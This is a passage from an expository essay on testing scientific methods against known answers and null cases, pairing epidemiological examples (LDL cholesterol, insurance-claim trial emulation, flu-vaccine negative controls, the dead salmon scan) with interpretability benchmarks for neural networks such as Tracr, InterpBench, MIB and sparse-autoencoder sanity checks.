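The diagram also contains more types of neuron and more loops than the theory needs. The number of contacts between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other. Older theories used a large ring, because a bump on a ring of only a few neurons was expected to get stuck at a few positions. Marcella Noorman and colleagues showed in 2024 that a very small ring can hold the bump anywhere, as long as its connections are finely tuned. The ring theory alone doesn't explain how the fly achieves that tuning.

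### Lowering LDL cholesterol by different routes

Epidemiologists who suspect that a treatment works through a certain mediator can look for other ways to change that mediator and check whether the outcome changes in proportion. They can use this test even though they can't swap states in an artery or build an artery from a description. The case for LDL cholesterol as a cause of heart disease depends heavily on this test, which HDL cholesterol failed.

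Statins make the liver produce less cholesterol, while ezetimibe makes the gut absorb less. In 2016 Michael Silverman and colleagues pooled trials of statins and of four other kinds of treatment, including ezetimibe, diet and an operation on the intestine. For each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol, the relative risk of a major vascular event was 0.77 with statins (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84) and 0.75 with the other treatments (0.66 to 0.86).

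Genetic evidence shows the same pattern. In 2016, Brian Ference and colleagues reported on variants in PCSK9 and in the gene for the enzyme that statins block, which affect LDL cholesterol by different routes. For variants in each gene, the odds ratio for cardiovascular events was 0.81 per 10 mg/dL reduction in LDL.

Statins, an intestinal operation and a cholesterol-absorption drug all give a similar benefit per unit of LDL reduction, which suggests that statins prevent heart attacks by lowering LDL. Statins also reduce inflammation, but if that explained their benefit, the operation and the other drug would each need a different side effect that happened to give the same benefit per unit. That would be an unlikely coincidence, and it becomes less likely with each new way of lowering LDL that gives a similar figure.

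However, the routes are less independent than they seem. Most of the treatments ultimately lower LDL by making liver cells display more LDL receptors, which remove the particles from the blood. This removes the particles and the cholesterol in them together, so the effects of cholesterol and particle number are hard to separate.

The genetic and drug effects also differ in size. An odds ratio of 0.81 for each 10 mg/dL corresponds to about 0.44 for each 1 mmol/L, a much larger reduction in risk than the trials found. The usual explanation is that damage depends on total exposure over a lifetime, and the variants act from birth while the drugs act for only a few years. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption about how the disease develops.

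The figures also can't show what LDL does inside the artery wall, where it might cause damage by getting trapped, changing chemically or attracting immune cells. And they don't guarantee that a new drug will help just because it lowers LDL, as the torcetrapib trial showed.

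## Checking the methods against known answers and null cases

The evidence on LDL tests one claim about one disease. Researchers can also test the method behind a claim by applying it to a system whose mechanism they already know, or to a case where there is nothing to find. Jonas and Kording ran the first kind of test when they used lesions to study a microprocessor, and researchers use control tasks to run the second kind on probes. If a method misses a known mechanism or reports one where none exists, its results elsewhere deserve less trust, even if they look plausible.

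### Networks that follow a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages these marks over the positions up to and including the current one. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Researchers can therefore test whether an interpretability method finds the MLP and the head, and whether it correctly identifies what each one computes.

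Compiled networks are odd, though. Most of their weights are zero, and each intermediate result has its own dimensions that no other step uses. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained networks to follow known programs. During training they made the same swaps in the program and in the network, and penalised the network whenever the two outputs differed. This wasn't enough. Parts with no role in the program could still affect the output, even when the parts that had a role passed every swap. So they added a penalty for any change in output when they swapped a part that was supposed to do nothing. (Anyone who reports a perfect interchange intervention accuracy for an ordinary network should worry about the same thing.)

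InterpBench contains 86 of these small transformers, including one trained on a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for the sentence about Ann and Tom. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the others to compare five automatic circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which discards connections whose removal barely changes the output, clearly beat a method that learns which components to switch off. Earlier comparisons had left this unclear because they relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand. A method that estimates the effect of every patch from gradients did badly, but a version that takes the gradients in several steps performed similarly to ACDC.

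The "known answer" here is mostly the location of each variable, because training fixes which head or MLP holds it but not how the network computes it.

### A benchmark where only some answers are known

MIB, a benchmark released in 2025, compares circuit-finding methods on an InterpBench network, whose true circuit is known, and on four language models. On the InterpBench network, it measures how well a method separates the connections in the true circuit from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nobody knows the true circuits of the language models, so there it measures how closely the circuits a method finds reproduce the model's behaviour. The stepwise gradient methods did best overall, and one of them scored highest on the known circuit, at 0.81.

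Oddly, exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection instead of estimating it, scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than the 0.44 of a random ranking. But on GPT-2's two-name task it had the best score of any method, at 0.02, where 0 is ideal and a random ranking gets 0.75. One possible reason is that exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which can miss joint effects. Or perhaps a circuit can reproduce GPT-2's behaviour well without being the one GPT-2 uses, in which case the 0.02 is weaker evidence that exact patching found the right circuit. It is hard to tell without knowing GPT-2's true circuit.

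MIB also tests whether methods can find where a model holds a particular variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. 17 + 25 carries a one and 30 + 47 doesn't, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. At the layer where distributed alignment search did best, such swaps gave the expected answer 65% of the time in Llama-3.1 and 35% of the time in Gemma-2. Nobody designed the algorithm these models use to add, so a low score could mean that the method failed to find the carry or that the models don't add by carrying.

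The methods did better on multiple-choice questions, and the differences between them are easier to interpret. In locating where Llama-3.1 represents the position of the correct answer, distributed alignment search averaged 74% across layers, compared with 69% for selecting from the model's own units and 55% for selecting from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder features did worse than the model's own units, even though researchers use sparse autoencoders largely because they expect the features to be better units of analysis.

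### Built systems are tidier than trained ones

Someone could object that these tests matter little, because networks built for testing are tidier than ordinary ones and far tidier than brains. A method might fail on a purpose-built network and still work on an ordinary network or a brain, or the reverse.

The objection is much stronger against successes than against failures. If a method can't find a short program in a small network that performs a single task, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a large model with backup components and thousands of tasks. It might do better if it depends on some regularity that trained networks have and built ones lack, or if the test was unfair to it, as MIB's may have been to exact patching. A defender of the method should then be able to identify the regularity or explain what was unfair.

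A method's success on test networks is evidence that it will work on other networks only to the extent that both pose the same difficulties. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in InterpBench have too few features to show superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders are designed to handle superposition, so doing well on InterpBench would be little evidence that they can.

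Tests with known answers can include difficulties found in real models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct total number of features and the correct number active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. However, three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

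When every feature was equally common, the fourth kind of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, but one of the others found only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variation in the activations. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. Real features may be arranged less randomly than these, which could make them easier or harder to find. But good reconstruction alone is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found a model's features.

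### Imitating randomised trials with insurance claims

Epidemiologists can't build a population whose causal effects they already know, but for some drugs a randomised trial provides a trustworthy estimate of the effect. In 2023 Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues published the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which used American insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. The researchers followed patients from the day each one started a drug, which avoids the mistake in the studies that enrolled women already taking hormones.

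The correlation between the trials' results and those from the claims was 0.82. For the 16 trials that the claims data allowed them to imitate closely, it was 0.93. For the other 16 it was 0.53, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.83. The split was not part of the original plan, so it deserves some caution, but a later analysis by Rachel Heyard and colleagues supports the general idea. They traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials:

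- treatment that began in hospital, which claims don't capture
- existing treatments that patients had to stop when they joined
- drugs that take a long time to work, since patients outside trials often stop taking them too soon.

None of the three is confounding in the usual sense. In these cases the claims data answered a slightly different question from the trial.

The project's results are encouraging for careful observational studies of drugs, and I think the size of the correlation would have surprised many people after what happened with hormone therapy. But the results don't show that adjusted associations are reliable in general. The researchers chose trials that they had some chance of imitating with claims data, and they often compared people taking different drugs for the same condition. Such people tend to be alike, whereas people with high and low HDL cholesterol differ in many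 more ways. Agreement with a trial also can't check a claim about mediators.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested 8,064 small cubes of the scan for a difference between photographs and rest, using a threshold that a cube should pass by chance once in 1,000 tests. Sixteen cubes passed, including some in the salmon's brain.

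With 8,064 tests, we should expect about eight false positives even if the noise fully meets the tests' assumptions. When the researchers applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no active cubes remained. The fish is a very good check for false positives caused by running many tests. But it doesn't breathe or move its head, so a method that correctly finds no activity in a salmon might still mistake a living volunteer's movements for brain activity.

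Running an interpretability method on a network with random weights is a similar test. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder often ask a language model to explain each feature from examples of text that activate it. They then score the explanation by whether a language model can use it to pick out the words on which the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for the Pythia language models and for copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

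In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the random copies scored similarly to those from the trained model. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance in a control where each word got new random numbers every time it appeared, so lenient scoring alone doesn't explain the similarity.

The explanations of the random networks' features may well be true. A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so a feature can reliably pick out one word, and "active on this word" is then a correct explanation. But a high score does not show that the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found one sign of learning that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few.

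Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well explanations fitted the features, their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90. On a test of editing particular facts, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The remaining parts were still trained, so these are not pure null cases. In one version, training could also move each feature's direction up to about 37° from its random starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn. The similar results show that the usual scores are poor at distinguishing a fully trained autoencoder from a partly random one, but they don't show that trained features are meaningless.

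### Damage of the same size

Ablation needs a null case too. When researchers replace a block's output x with its average x̄, they add x̄ − x to the network's running sum. Accuracy may fall because the network has lost what the block computed, or because any disturbance of that size at that point would lower it.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separate the two by shuffling the numbers in the disturbance. This keeps its size and location but scrambles its content. For each block they calculate:

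content effect = accuracy after the shuffled disturbance − accuracy after the real ablation

In the smallest of three versions of MambaVision, an image-recognition network, ablating the most damaging block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. Researchers running a standard study would have called it the most important block. But the shuffled disturbances lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, so most or all of the damage seems to come from the block's position. Averaged over the network's 12 blocks, the content effect was close to zero (90% interval −0.044 to +0.016 points).

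A null that always matched the real ablation would be useless, so Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two other image networks. In both, ablating some blocks did more harm than the shuffled disturbance, by up to 4.2 points in the first network and 1.0 in the second. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because ablating its blocks does so little damage, 0.34 points on average compared with 2.1 and 1.7 in the other two. As a share of the damage, MambaVision's content effect (0.20) was far below the first network's (0.91) but about the same as the second's (0.24).

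What MambaVision's six attention blocks compute clearly matters, but removing them one at a time hid this, much as it would for two units that can each do the other's job. Removing all six together lowered the score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Shuffled disturbances to the same blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, even when the shuffling preserved how the disturbances lined up with one another.

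### Deaths that a flu vaccine can't prevent

Epidemiologists can look for an effect on a negative-control outcome, which is an outcome the exposure can't influence. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues used one to check the apparent benefits of flu vaccination in 72,527 people aged 65 and over. During the flu season, vaccinated people's risk of death was 0.56 times that of unvaccinated people. Before the season, when there was hardly any flu to prevent, the apparent benefit was even larger, with a relative risk of 0.39.

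The vaccine can't have caused that difference. It probably arose because people who were already close to death tended not to get vaccinated. Adjusting for diagnoses in medical records, the usual way to correct for this, made the bias worse by moving the estimates further from 1.

Dividing the estimate of 0.56 by the negative control's 0.39 does not reliably correct it, because the division assumes that the bias stayed constant. The result would be 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine increased deaths by 44%. The bias probably shrank as the frailest unvaccinated people died, since the relative risk had risen to 0.74 by the end of the flu season. A negative control can also miss bias. If the researchers had used an outcome that has little to do with frailty, they might have found no difference and trusted the 0.56.

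### Precise scores for patches and swaps

A method can pass all these checks and still give a misleading result by chance, particularly if researchers watch the results come in and stop when they like what they see. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers guarantees against this for experiments that score interventions between 0 and 1. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers. Let θ be the true average score over all of those, and θ̂ the average over n randomly chosen trials. If the researcher fixes n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

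|θ̂ − θ| ≤ √(log(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

For 2,000 trials and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.03. The formula no longer applies if someone checks after every hundred trials and stops when the results look favourable, because each check is another chance for a false positive, much as each of the thousands of cubes tested in the salmon was. Asiaee uses margins that remain valid however often someone checks. The simple version is wider, about 0.07 after 2,000 trials. A version that accounts for how much the scores vary reduced the margin to about 0.005 for circuits in GPT-2 small. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions they suspect will fail, then reweight the results to represent the original population.

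This improves on reporting a bare average, but the guarantee covers only the stated interventions. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept half of the units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A certificate for the 10% swaps would be correct, but it would not show that agreement falls at 50%.

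The guarantee also covers only what the score measures. For the two-name task, Asiaee certified in 102 trials that patching a set of 13 attention heads recovers at least 90% of the model's normal preference for the right name. A set of 3 heads passed the same test after 110 trials. Both certificates can be correct, since they concern how much of the behaviour each set restores, not which heads GPT-2 normally relies on. This method would also certify the misleading patch in the three-unit network very quickly. As Asiaee points out, the method solves the problem of estimation but not identification.
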